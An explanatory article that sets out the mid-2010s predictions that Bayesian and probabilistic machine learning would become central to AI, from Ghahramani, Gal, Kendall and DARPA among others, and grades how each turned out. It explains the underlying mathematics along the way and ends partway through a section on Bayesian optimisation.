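# Predictions that probabilistic machine learning would become central to AI, and how they turned out

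## Background: probability and uncertainty in neural networks

Probabilistic machine learning uses probability distributions to represent what is unknown. Researchers disagree about how much a system must represent this way to count as probabilistic. In the mid-2010s, several prominent researchers predicted that AI would come to depend on such methods. Most of them meant Bayesian inference, which considers many possible explanations of the data and weights each by its probability, whereas the neural networks setting records at the time used a single explanation.

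### Models, parameters and point estimates

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Different values of θ give different predictions from the same input. A straight line through a scatter of points has two parameters, a slope and an intercept. A neural network is a much longer formula that passes the input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The weights are the parameters, and modern networks have millions or billions of them.

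Training sets the values of a network's parameters, θ. In a network that sorts images into classes, the last layer outputs a probability for each class, and the training data D supply the right answers. The likelihood p(D|θ) is the probability that the network with parameters θ gives to those answers. Maximum likelihood training searches for the θ that makes this probability as large as possible. In practice, a computer starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises the likelihood of a small batch of examples. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so most classifiers are maximum likelihood models, whether or not their builders think about them statistically.

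The result is a point estimate, a single best setting of the parameters, with no record of how many other settings would have fitted the data almost as well. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which is mathematically the same as multiplying the likelihood by a prior that favours small weights. This still yields only one setting, so Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) class such solutions as "not Bayesian per se" in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*.

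### Bayes' rule and a coin

Bayesian inference gives θ itself a probability distribution. It begins with a prior p(θ), which states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the data have come in. The denominator p(D), known as the evidence, is the average of the likelihood over the whole prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one. To predict an output y for a new input x, one averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability:

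p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) argues that averaging predictions over possible parameter values makes a method Bayesian, more than using a prior or Bayes' rule does.

A coin example shows the difference between maximum likelihood and Bayesian prediction. Suppose a coin with chance θ of landing heads lands heads 3 times in 3 tosses. The likelihood is θ³, which is largest at θ = 1, so maximum likelihood predicts heads on the next toss with probability 1. The Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, here a uniform one, on which every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The evidence is the integral of θ³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/4, so the posterior is 4θ³. Averaging θ over that posterior gives the integral of 4θ⁴ from 0 to 1, so the Bayesian prediction is heads with probability 4/5 and tails with probability 1/5.

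After 300 heads in 300 tosses, maximum likelihood still predicts heads with probability 1, while the Bayesian prediction has risen to 301/302, or about 0.997. (The general formula for s heads in n tosses is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the 18th century.) The gap between the two predictions has shrunk from 0.2 to about 0.003, and the posterior's standard deviation has fallen from 0.16 to 0.003.

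Ghahramani (2015), in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, cites the classical result that, under certain regularity conditions, the posterior of a model with a fixed set of parameters concentrates around a single point near the maximum likelihood estimate as data accumulate. With enough data, then, the Bayesian calculation takes far more computation and gives almost the same answer as maximum likelihood. The value of Bayesian methods for large networks therefore depends heavily on whether those networks ever have enough data for this to happen.

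Ghahramani gave two reasons for thinking that big datasets would not make the averaging pointless. Some Bayesian models have in effect infinitely many parameters, so they keep learning however much data there is. Also, many big datasets are really collections of small ones. A hospital system, for example, may hold millions of records but have little data on any one patient. Wilson's reason is that the data usually leave a neural network's weights underdetermined, so many settings fit about equally well and the posterior stays spread out. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe the normal case as millions of parameters fitted to thousands of data points, and Arbel and colleagues agree that networks do not operate where the posterior collapses.

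However, averaging over a spread-out posterior helps only if the weight settings that fit the data make different predictions on new inputs, as Wilson and Izmailov also stress. Large language models train on trillions of words, usually more words than they have parameters, so the picture of thousands of data points does not describe them. How much averaging would change their predictions has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the parameter count.

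### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations themselves, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Someone who has seen only three tosses of a coin is also unsure of its probability of heads, and more tosses reduce that uncertainty.

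Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can produce the same predicted probability in a neural network. Suppose a classifier gives a 50% chance that a scan shows a tumour. If every plausible setting of the weights gives 50%, the scan is ambiguous. If half of the settings give 99% and the other half give 1%, the average is still 50%, but the training data did not settle the question and more examples would help. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) explains that the output probabilities of a single network aim to capture aleatoric uncertainty, while the variation in predictions across the posterior measures epistemic uncertainty. A point estimate has no such variation. This matters most for inputs far from the training data, where many different functions remain consistent with that data and epistemic uncertainty should grow.

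A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims given a probability of 80% come true about 80% of the time. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that calibration is independent of accuracy. For example, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

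Wilson and Izmailov trace the overconfidence common in image classifiers to neglected epistemic uncertainty, because training picks one of many models that fit the data and loses the information that they disagree. The coin, with its probability of 1 after three tosses, is an extreme case. But ordinary training already rewards calibration, because the log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. With enough data, a point estimate can therefore be well calibrated. A Bayesian network can also be badly calibrated if it has a poor prior or uses a crude approximation. Good calibration in a deployed system is therefore weak evidence about whether the system does anything Bayesian.

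### Why exact inference fails, and what replaces it

The integral for the coin took one line because there was only one parameter. For a network, p(D) is an integral over every weight at once, and the likelihood depends on the weights in such a complicated way that no formula for the integral exists. Brute force is infeasible, since trying just ten values per weight in a network of a million weights would take ten to the power of one million evaluations. Two particular settings of the weights are easy to compare, because p(D) cancels from the ratio of their posterior probabilities, but it is hard to know how much probability lies on all the other settings.

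Bayesian deep learning puts a probability distribution over a network's weights and averages predictions over it. It relies on approximate inference, which estimates the posterior when calculating it exactly would take too much computation. Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions, often one that gives each weight its own independent Gaussian (bell curve), and searches for the member closest to the true posterior. This search avoids the intractable integral for p(D) and is an optimisation problem of the kind that neural network software already handles.

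The Laplace approximation takes a network trained in the usual way and fits a Gaussian around its weights. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where changing the weights worsens the fit more. Its full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which means a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so practical versions keep only part of the matrix.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step to discourage overfitting. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at test time, running the same input through the network repeatedly, averaging the results and using their spread to measure uncertainty. This takes almost no work to implement, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, and engineers often set the dropout rate without using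 the data.

Sampling methods move randomly through the space of weights, following rules that ensure that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They become exact if they run for long enough, but for a large network that can be prohibitively long. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling is ready to overtake the alternatives, but even they put its typical current uses at only millions of parameters.

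A deep ensemble is the simplest of these methods. It averages the predictions of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random start. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who recommended five copies, introduced it as a non-Bayesian alternative, and whether it is Bayesian has been disputed since. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting is correct and averages over the possibilities until there is enough data to identify it, whereas an ensemble combines models to get a more powerful one. Wilson and Izmailov replied that networks of the same design, each trained to fit the same data, behave just as a Bayesian average does and converge as the amount of data grows. They see an ensemble as a rough estimate of the prediction integral, using several well-chosen points where ordinary training uses one.

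Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, deep ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging with a prior learned from the data. Suppose a prior puts all its weight on settings that fit the data equally well. Bayes' rule then multiplies each of them by the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. If those settings are also the best-fitting ones, no other prior gives the data a higher p(D), so a procedure that picks its prior by maximising p(D) can produce exactly that ensemble. The proof is sound, but a single maximum likelihood network also meets its conditions, with a "prior" concentrated on one point. By that standard all ordinary training is Bayesian, and the label no longer distinguishes one method from another. Sommer and Rügamer take the narrower view that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. For judging predictions,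 whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian matters less than the fact that it averages over several settings, whereas a point estimate uses only one.

### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Much of the difficulty in scoring the predictions of the 2010s comes from the word itself, which covers at least three things.

One use of probability in neural networks is a distribution over outputs. A classifier that gives 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog" produces such a distribution, and so does a language model that gives a probability to every possible next word. The weights that produce these probabilities can be a point estimate, with a single value for each weight.

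Another is a generative model of data, which describes how the observations arise and can also be used to draw new, imaginary ones. Ghahramani's example is a small diagnostic model in which a genetic predisposition raises the chance of a rare disease and the disease raises the chance of a symptom. Before any evidence, the patient has the disease with probability 0.000011. Observing the symptom raises this to 0.00088, and observing a genetic marker as well raises it to 0.06. Every step uses Bayes' rule, but the model treats the strengths of the connections as constants known without uncertainty.

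The most demanding meaning is a posterior distribution over what the system has learned, whether parameters or hypotheses. It includes Bayesian deep learning, where the unknowns are weights, and systems where the unknowns are rival theories or statements about the world.

Ghahramani's review switches between these meanings. It correctly says that the leading networks do not explicitly represent uncertainty about their parameters, and elsewhere, using a different meaning, it also correctly calls a translation network with 384 million parameters a probabilistic model.

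A forecast that AI would become "probabilistic" therefore has two readings. On the strong reading, leading AI systems would represent uncertainty about their own parameters or hypotheses. On the weak reading, they would only need to use probability distributions somewhere, such as over outputs. Forecasters deserve little credit for the weak reading, which was already close to true when the forecasts appeared because classifiers produced probabilities. The strong reading was a riskier prediction. Some systems fall between the two. A deep ensemble partly fits the strong reading, whatever it is called, and the diagnostic model assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses about the patient but represents no uncertainty about its own parameters.

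### The position in 2015

Deep learning's rise to dominance began in 2012, when a convolutional network (a design suited to images) trained on graphics processors did exceptionally well on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. By 2015 deep networks led in speech recognition and image classification using point estimates, so anyone who predicted a Bayesian future then was predicting that the field would change direction. Ghahramani acknowledged that deep networks had succeeded with point estimates, and placed his hopes in problems where a decision depends on how uncertain the system is.

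Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that would estimate how probable statements are by weighing explanations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its core as a predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. This depends on approximate Bayesian inference working at the scale of leading AI systems. The strong reading of the earlier predictions required the same thing, so the record of those predictions is evidence about whether Scientist AI can work.

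## What reviews, theses and lectures predicted from 2014 to 2018

The best-known prediction appeared in *Nature* on 27 May 2015, in a review of probabilistic machine learning by Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor at Cambridge who led the Machine Learning Group there. His central thesis was that intelligence and learning, in many respects, "depend crucially on the careful probabilistic representation of uncertainty". He also made a forecast that ran to May 2025, writing that "the coming decade promises substantial advances" in AI and machine learning based on the probabilistic framework.

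### The review in *Nature*

Much of Ghahramani's case rested on what rational belief requires. He cited the Dutch book theorems, which show that anyone who bets according to their degrees of belief is safe from a sure loss only if those beliefs obey the rules of probability. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance to no rain. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays £1.20 and collects £1, whatever the weather.

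This is a good argument that beliefs should be coherent, but it is a weaker basis for forecasting what engineers will build, because approximating coherent beliefs may take more computation than it is worth. Ghahramani called efficient computation the central challenge of the field, but he thought researchers were meeting it because new inference methods could handle millions of data points with a competitive amount of computation. He also cited GaussianFace, a face recognition system based on Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions), which he wrote outperformed both humans and deep learning.

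Ghahramani named five areas to watch, including probabilistic programming, in which the user writes a program that simulates how the data arise, with random numbers wherever something is unknown. A general inference engine then works backwards to find which random choices would have produced the observed data. A biologist might write a simulator in which unmeasured proteins regulate genes, supply the measured gene activity, and let the engine infer what the proteins were doing. Deriving an inference method by hand often took months. Cutting this to minutes or seconds, Ghahramani wrote, "will massively accelerate the deployment of machine learning systems". He was more cautious about probabilistic programming as a whole, writing that it "could prove revolutionary for machine intelligence and scientific modelling".

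Ghahramani's second area was Bayesian optimisation, a way to find the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, such as the efficacy of a drug as its formula varies. The method keeps a posterior over possible functions and next evaluates the point with the best combination of high predicted value and high uncertainty. He described such methods as the best available and noted their use in tuning neural network training.

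His third area was data compression. A symbol that a model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a symbol with probability 1/16 takes four. Better prediction therefore makes files smaller. "Future advances in compression will come with advances in probabilistic machine learning", he wrote. But he also noted that all the common lossless compression programs can already be seen as probabilistic models of sequences. If any such program counts as probabilistic machine learning, the forecast could hardly fail. A stronger reading is that the advances would come from compressors like the Sequence Memoizer, a Bayesian model that was among the world's best at the time.

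The fourth area was the automatic discovery of models. Ghahramani's group had built a prototype called the Automatic Statistician, which searched through combinations of simple components (trends, cycles, noise) and chose among them mainly by the evidence p(D). It then wrote a report of 5 to 15 pages in English. In one data series from about 1960 to 1995, it found nine components, the first four of which explained 90.5% of the variation. Ghahramani wrote that efforts to automate data analysis "may ultimately result in AI systems for data science".

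The last area was hierarchical modelling, which learns many related models at once. He saw it as a way to handle big collections of small data sets, such as patient records, where "it becomes necessary to build a model for each person" and to link the models so that each can use information from similar people.

Ghahramani limited these claims. He listed the recent successes of deep networks in speech recognition, image classification and "prediction of words in text", and wrote that "my focus will not be on these types of pattern recognition problems", where large amounts of data were available. Developers first train large language models to predict words in text, so a critic can't fairly count the success of those models against his five areas.

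However, the exclusion does not apply to his last sentence, where he wrote that probabilistic modelling "will continue to play a central role" as AI systems grow more powerful. That claim covers the whole field, including systems that learn from very large data sets.

### Lectures in 2015 and 2017

Later in 2015, Ghahramani gave the Posner Lecture at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. His abstract, *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2015), covers most of the same topics and contains no forecast. It describes probabilistic modelling as "one of the principal approaches" to designing algorithms that learn from data.

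Ghahramani was more specific in his Strachey Lecture at the University of Oxford in March 2017. He called deep learning methods revolutionary, then listed their limitations. Deep networks often needed millions of examples and took a lot of computing power to train and run. They were finicky to optimise, and people found them hard to trust because they were black boxes. They were also "poor at representing uncertainty", and carefully constructed inputs could make them give wrong answers with great confidence.

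Bayesian methods directly address only some of these complaints. They should help with small data sets and misplaced confidence, but averaging over many settings of the weights requires more computation.

Ghahramani's main example was a self-driving car. If the system gives a probability of 0.1 that a pedestrian is in front of the car, he said, "I want that to mean 10%". He argued that without confidence levels that people can trust, "you can't really build mission critical systems" in areas such as health care and driving. He was asking for calibration, and he presented Bayesian inference as the natural way to get it. But a network with a single setting of its weights can also be well calibrated, so a safe car with calibrated outputs would not by itself show that he was right about Bayesian inference.

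He kept the review's conditional wording on probabilistic programming: "if our vision actually plays out, this could really revolutionise scientific modelling". He also predicted that his group would release the Automatic Statistician in a couple of months, though he admitted that he kept saying "very soon". He closed by saying that the probabilistic framework was not the only way to do machine learning, but that it was "a really useful organising principle" and compatible with deep learning.

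### Gal's thesis

Yarin Gal, who had worked with Ghahramani at Cambridge, tried to make Bayesian neural networks more practical. In the introduction to his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016), he acknowledged that some existing methods "haven't really caught-on within the deep learning community", perhaps because they were impractical. He wrote that a practical tool would have to work with large data sets and complex models, without requiring engineers to change designs that already worked.

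His solution was dropout, the training technique that switches off random units. Write M for a matrix of ordinary weights. Switching off random units amounts to using the random matrix

W = M · diag(z)

where z is a list of random ones and zeros. Gal treated the distribution of W as an approximation to the posterior and asked which M brings it closest to the true one. This is variational inference, and he proved that the quantity to optimise is the same one that dropout training already optimises. An engineer who had trained a network with dropout had therefore, on this account, already done the inference.

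The uncertainty estimate comes from repeated runs with dropout left on. If T runs on the same input give the numbers y₁ to y_T, then

mean ≈ (1/T) Σ yₜ

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ yₜ² − mean²

The term 1/τ is the assumed observation noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. The rest is the spread between runs, which represents epistemic uncertainty. In Gal's 2017 slides, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, the whole procedure takes five lines of code and ten runs.

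In the thesis's closing chapter, Gal concluded that "many modern deep learning systems perform approximate Bayesian inference", because many deep learning tools used dropout or some similar form of random noise. This was a claim about 2016, not a forecast, and it would remain true only if engineers kept using such noise. It also counts a system as Bayesian because of how it was trained, even if the engineers switch dropout off afterwards and use only one prediction. On the strong reading, the deployed system would have to use the spread in its predictions between runs.

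Gal's diagnosis can be tested in a way that most claims of the period can't. If impracticality held Bayesian networks back, a method that provided uncertainty estimates "for free", as he put it, should have spread quickly.

His claims about the future were more modest. He thought researchers could answer open questions in linguistics with models that combine deep learning and interpretable Bayesian components, and he ended by hoping that his framework would lay the foundations of "a new and exciting field of study".

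He also reported some evidence that using uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed. In active learning, a network picks the examples that a human should label next. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network that picked the images it was most unsure about reached 5% error with as few as 295 labelled images, against 835 when it picked at random. However, the same slides show that methods that also learned from unlabelled images could do better. With 1,000 labels, the best of these had an error of 1.32%, against 1.64% for the best uncertainty-based method.

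### Self-driving cars

The boldest wording came from people working on self-driving cars. At IJCAI 2017, a large AI conference, Alex Kendall of Cambridge presented a paper he had written with Gal and others. He concluded in his slides that deep learning is not enough and that "we need Bayesian deep learning for safe autonomous vehicles". The same year, he extended the claim to AI in general in the title of a blog post, *Deep Learning Is Not Good Enough, We Need Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI*.

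*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) gives the full argument. Driving software is usually a chain of components that perceive the scene, predict how other road users will move, and decide what to do. If the perception component passes on only its best guess, the later components treat that guess as fact. In May 2016 a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for the bright sky, and the driver died. Gal's thesis and Kendall's post also begin their arguments about cars with this crash.

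McAllister and colleagues wanted each software component in an autonomous vehicle (AV) to accept and output probability distributions. In their hypothetical example, a car approaches a junction and its cameras miss an oncoming vehicle's indicator light. Ordinary software would predict that the vehicle will go straight on. Bayesian software might also miss the light, but it would pass its uncertainty to the planning component, which could then allow for a turn and avoid a crash. The paper did not compare the two designs on a road or in a simulator, so its claim that Bayesian methods are "critical for safe AVs" rested on reasoning.

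They proposed that "not one, but all components" should use Bayesian deep learning. They doubted that uncertainties from methods such as ensembles could be combined meaningfully along a chain of components. They also acknowledged that existing Bayesian approximations tended to underestimate uncertainty and that drawing repeated samples was hard to do in real time. They knew of no work on how a prediction component should handle uncertain input.

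Their broad definition of Bayesian deep learning makes the claim much harder to score. They counted a network if it put distributions over its weights or if it learned "a direct mapping to probabilistic outputs", which a network with a single setting of its weights can do. Under this definition, a car whose software predicts several possible paths for a pedestrian and gives each a probability could satisfy the slogan. Kendall's audience probably understood the term more strictly, since his slides contrast Bayesian deep learning with ordinary deep learning and list epistemic uncertainty as one of the two types of uncertainty to capture.

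### Two surveys

*Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2014) argued that models were growing faster than the useful information in the data. Large models would therefore overfit badly, learning the quirks of their training data and predicting badly on new data, unless something restrained them. Averaging over a posterior is one such restraint, so the survey concluded that "Bayesian methods are becoming increasingly relevant in the big data era". The survey first appeared in 2014, but its later revision cites work from 2016, so the wording may date from either year.

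Zhu and colleagues reported one large success with topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of subjects. A system running on 6,000 machines had fitted 2,000 topics to 5 billion documents in 20 hours. But they acknowledged that the most flexible Bayesian models had "very few real applications". They also noted that Bayesian software made poor use of graphics processors, while convenient tools such as TensorFlow had greatly helped deep learning in industry.

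Wang and Yeung (2016) argued in *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning* that deep learning could handle seeing, reading and hearing, but that a real AI system also had to think. They wrote that thinking could involve causal inference, logical deduction and dealing with uncertainty, which was "apparently beyond the capability of conventional deep learning methods". A doctor, for example, must look at a scan and also work out what disease would explain all the symptoms together. Wang and Yeung believed that probabilistic graphical models, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities like Ghahramani's small diagnostic model, were better suited to this kind of thinking.

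They therefore wanted to combine a neural network for perception with a graphical model for inference. They called this "Bayesian deep learning", and called a network with distributions over its weights a "Bayesian neural network". So "Bayesian deep learning" had at least two meanings within a year or so, and evidence for one kind of system isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

Their claim about thinking is among the most informative of the period because they named something that ordinary deep learning supposedly could not do. They also expected applications to spread to tasks such as predicting links in a network, and systems that include Bayesian neural networks to become "more and more scalable".

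### DARPA and Uber

DARPA (2013), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a funding programme called Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning in March 2013. The agency said that every new application of machine learning "requires a Herculean effort", even from a team of experts. The programme aimed to let people build useful applications without being experts in machine learning. In *DARPA Envisions the Future of Machine Learning* (2013), RoboticsTomorrow's reprint of the announcement, the programme manager, Kathleen Fisher, compared this aim to "what the advent of high-level program languages 50 years ago did" for software.

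DARPA's programme page gave a 46-month schedule, in three phases through 2017, and qualified its promise with "if successful". One contractor, Charles River Analytics, received a contract worth over $5.7 million. Journalists and developers were curious but uncommitted. Cronin (2013), for example, asked in *What is probabilistic programming?* whether the effort would pay off and how long it would take.

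If people without expertise now build machine learning applications using some other technology, DARPA correctly predicted what people wanted but not how they would get it.

Uber bought Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that Ghahramani had co-founded, and made him co-director of its new AI laboratory. In the Oxford lecture he said the company was interested because it needed to forecast demand, personalise its services and make decisions under uncertainty. By May 2018 he was Uber's chief scientist. According to the programme for his talk that month, *Deep dive into probabilistic machine learning* (Ghahramani, 2018), he would explain where the approach fitted into the company's research. Hiring a leading advocate of the approach is weaker evidence of commitment than a research programme dedicated to it, because the company could use his expertise on other work.

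### Forecasts, needs and hopes

These authors made claims of different kinds, and the same outcome can count for one and say nothing about another.

Forecasts use "will" or an equivalent, as in Ghahramani's last sentence. A forecast is wrong if the event does not happen, but if it has no deadline, a defender can always say the event may still happen.

Statements of need, such as Kendall's, have the form "Y requires X", which is not a prediction that anyone will build X. Kendall's claim is false if safe self-driving cars exist without Bayesian deep learning, and untested if no safe self-driving cars exist. If such cars exist and use Bayesian deep learning, the claim could be true, but another method might have worked as well. Some statements of need also specify a result but no method. Gal's slides contain the line "We need a way to tell what our model knows and what not", which almost any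 researcher would accept.

Conditional hopes are worded with "could", "may" or "if". In slides for a 2017 paper on computer vision, Kendall and Gal asked "What if we could capture uncertainty in modern computer vision?", and suggested detecting anomalies and learning from few labelled images. Such hopes are almost impossible to refute, and mainly show which directions the author thought were worth funding or studying.

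Few of the claims included a timeframe. Ghahramani gave the clearest one, a decade. DARPA's programme had an end date, but the agency did not promise its revolution by then. None of the quoted claims specifies a result that would show it to be wrong.

### Who made the predictions

Nearly all of these authors were advocates of methods they had helped to develop. In his *Nature* article, Ghahramani acknowledged the DARPA programme that he also cited as a sign of interest in probabilistic programming, and a Google award for the Automatic Statistician. It is normal for experts to review their own field, but a researcher who expected Bayesian methods to remain marginal had little reason to write a survey of them, so these texts overstate how optimistic the field was. The same issue of *Nature* carried a review of deep learning with quite different expectations.

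The texts are not independent either. Gal had published with Ghahramani, and Gal and Kendall both co-wrote the paper on vehicle safety, whose authors all belonged to Cambridge's engineering department. Zhu and colleagues worked in Beijing, but the revised version of their survey shares several phrases with Ghahramani's review. Because of these links, if the Cambridge predictions failed, they should count as closer to one failure than five separate ones.

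People also remember slogans better than their caveats. Kendall's title is easier to quote than the list of unsolved problems in the paper by McAllister and colleagues. A record built from prominent statements therefore tends to make the advocates look more certain than they were, so a fair score has to consider each prediction together with its caveats.

### The claims to score

The table lists fifteen claims specific enough to check. If a claim is about one field, such as compression, both readings apply to the leading systems in that field. Two entries describe the state of the art at the time, and the test for them is whether the description was right and stayed right.

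| Claim | Kind | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghahramani, 2015: the probabilistic framework will bring "substantial advances" | Forecast, due May 2025 | Major advances came from systems that represent uncertainty about parameters or hypotheses | Major advances came from systems that output probabilities |
| Ghahramani, 2015: probabilistic modelling will stay central as AI grows more powerful | Forecast, no date | Leading AI systems keep a posterior over parameters or hypotheses | Leading AI systems use probability distributions somewhere |
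| Ghahramani, 2015: advances in compression will come from probabilistic machine learning | Forecast, no date | The best compressors average over a posterior | The best compressors use learned probabilities for the next symbol |
| Ghahramani, 2015: probabilistic programming could revolutionise AI and science | Hope | Automatic posterior inference is a standard way to build AI systems and scientific models | Some researchers regularly write models as probabilistic programs |
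| Ghahramani, 2015: Bayesian optimisation is the best method for expensive functions | Description of 2015 | Methods with a posterior over the function still lead, including for tuning neural networks | Such methods remain in regular use |
| Ghahramani, 2015: automation may lead to AI systems for data science | Hope | Such systems exist and weigh rival statistical models by their probability | Such systems exist and report probabilities |
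| Ghahramani, 2015: personalisation requires an uncertain model of each person | Need | Leading systems keep a posterior for each patient or customer | Leading systems give personalised probabilities |
| Ghahramani, 2017: safety-critical systems need trustworthy confidence levels | Need | They need a posterior to get them | They need calibrated outputs, however obtained |
| Gal, 2016: many deep learning systems already perform approximate Bayesian inference | Description of 2016 | Deployed systems use the resulting uncertainty | Their training matches a form of approximate inference |
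| Kendall, 2017: safe autonomous vehicles need Bayesian deep learning | Need | They need distributions over network weights | They need networks with probabilistic outputs |
| McAllister and colleagues, 2017: every component of the driving software should use it | Need | Every component represents and passes on epistemic uncertainty | Components pass on probabilities instead of single guesses |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2014, later revised: Bayesian methods are increasingly relevant as a guard against overfitting | Forecast, no date | Large models need posterior averaging to predict well | Large models need some restraint that has a Bayesian interpretation |
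| Wang and Yeung, 2016: thinking is beyond conventional deep learning and calls for graphical models | Need | Systems that reason well contain explicit probabilities over hidden causes | Systems that reason well output probabilities |
| Wang and Yeung, 2016: systems with Bayesian neural networks will become more scalable | Forecast, no date | They reach the size of leading networks | They grow larger than they were in 2016 |
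| DARPA, 2013: probabilistic programming could let non-experts build machine learning applications | Hope, programme through 2017 | Non-experts build them with probabilistic programming languages | Non-experts build them with any tools that use probabilities |

Each claim receives one of four grades. A claim *held* if events matched it under the reading being graded. It *held in a changed form* if the predicted benefit came from a different method, or if the predicted method became important for a different purpose. It *failed* if its deadline passed without the outcome, or if leading systems achieved the goal without what the author called necessary. A forecast without a deadline also failed if leading systems went about ten years without using the method. A claim is *too vague to score* if no plausible state of the field in 2026 would have contradicted it.

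The two readings of a claim can get different grades. A claim that something is needed to reach a goal gets no grade until someone reaches that goal.

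## How the predicted applications turned out

Weather forecasting is the clearest success among the applications that advocates of probabilistic machine learning named between 2015 and 2017. Weather services in Europe and the United States now run neural networks that produce many possible forecasts, and these mostly beat the older physics-based systems. Bayesian optimisation and probabilistic programming found lasting uses in science and engineering, but the largest AI systems rely mainly on other tools, judging by their published methods. In compression, data analysis and recommendation, the benefits that Ghahramani expected came mostly from large neural networks with a single set of weights.

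| Application | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic programming | Failed in AI, held in parts of science | Held |
| Machine learning for non-experts | Failed | Held |
| Bayesian optimisation | Held for costly experiments, failed for the largest networks | Held |
| Data compression | Failed | Held |
| AI systems for data science | Held in a changed form | Held |
| Personalisation | Failed for recommendations, held for some drug doses | Held |
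| Weather forecasting | Held in a changed form | Held |
| Self-driving cars | Unknown, because companies publish too little | Held for predicting how other road users will move |

### Probabilistic programming

The inference engine of a probabilistic program works backwards from data to causes, and the simplest kind does this by trial and error. For the coin that landed heads on all three tosses, the engine picks a chance of heads at random, simulates three tosses, and keeps the pick only if all three land heads. Over many repetitions, it keeps about a quarter of the picks, and their average is 4/5, the same answer that Bayes' rule gave.

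This method is attractive because nobody has to derive a formula. But with a hundred precise measurements instead of three tosses, almost no simulated run would match the data. Practical engines search more efficiently, and the fastest ones limit what the program may contain. In 2015, Ghahramani described this trade-off between restricted languages such as Stan, which could infer the unknowns much faster, and more general ones such as Church and Anglican, which could express any probability distribution that a computer can compute.

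The restricted languages became standard tools in statistics. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra et al., 2020) used Stan to estimate the number of infections in 11 countries from recorded deaths. This is close to the scientific use Ghahramani had in mind.

Attaching an inference engine to a large existing simulator is harder. Baydin, Shao and colleagues (2019) attached one to Sherpa, a program particle physicists already used to simulate collisions, in *Etalumis*, but they needed a supercomputer.

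Developers of leading AI systems instead write their networks in tools such as PyTorch and JAX, which automatically calculate how a small change in each weight would change the training loss. The programmer describes the network, and the software derives the mathematics for training it. Ghahramani wanted the same division of labour, but his software would have produced a posterior, whereas PyTorch and JAX help find one good setting of the weights.

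His review mentioned an early tool of this kind, Theano, as an exception to the Bayesian pattern. In his 2017 lecture at the University of Oxford, he listed better software among the reasons for deep learning's rise. He was right that automating the mathematics would speed up machine learning, but optimisation was the mathematics that mattered most for AI.

Probabilistic programming changed parts of science but did not become a standard way to build AI. DARPA's hope for non-experts also failed in its strong form. People with no training in machine learning can now build an application by describing it to a language model, without needing a probabilistic programming language.

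### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation replaces an expensive function with a surrogate, a statistical model that is cheap to consult. For each point not yet tried, the surrogate gives a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ. An acquisition function then turns these two numbers into a score for how useful it would be to try that point. A common choice is the expected improvement over the best result so far, f*:

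EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*) / σ

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a chemist's best yield so far is 80%. The surrogate predicts 81% for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 78% for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 6. The expected improvement is 1.1 points for A and 1.5 for B, so the method picks B, even though B will probably do worse than the current best. Without the uncertainty estimates, it would have picked A. The chemist runs the experiment, updates the surrogate with the result, and repeats the process.

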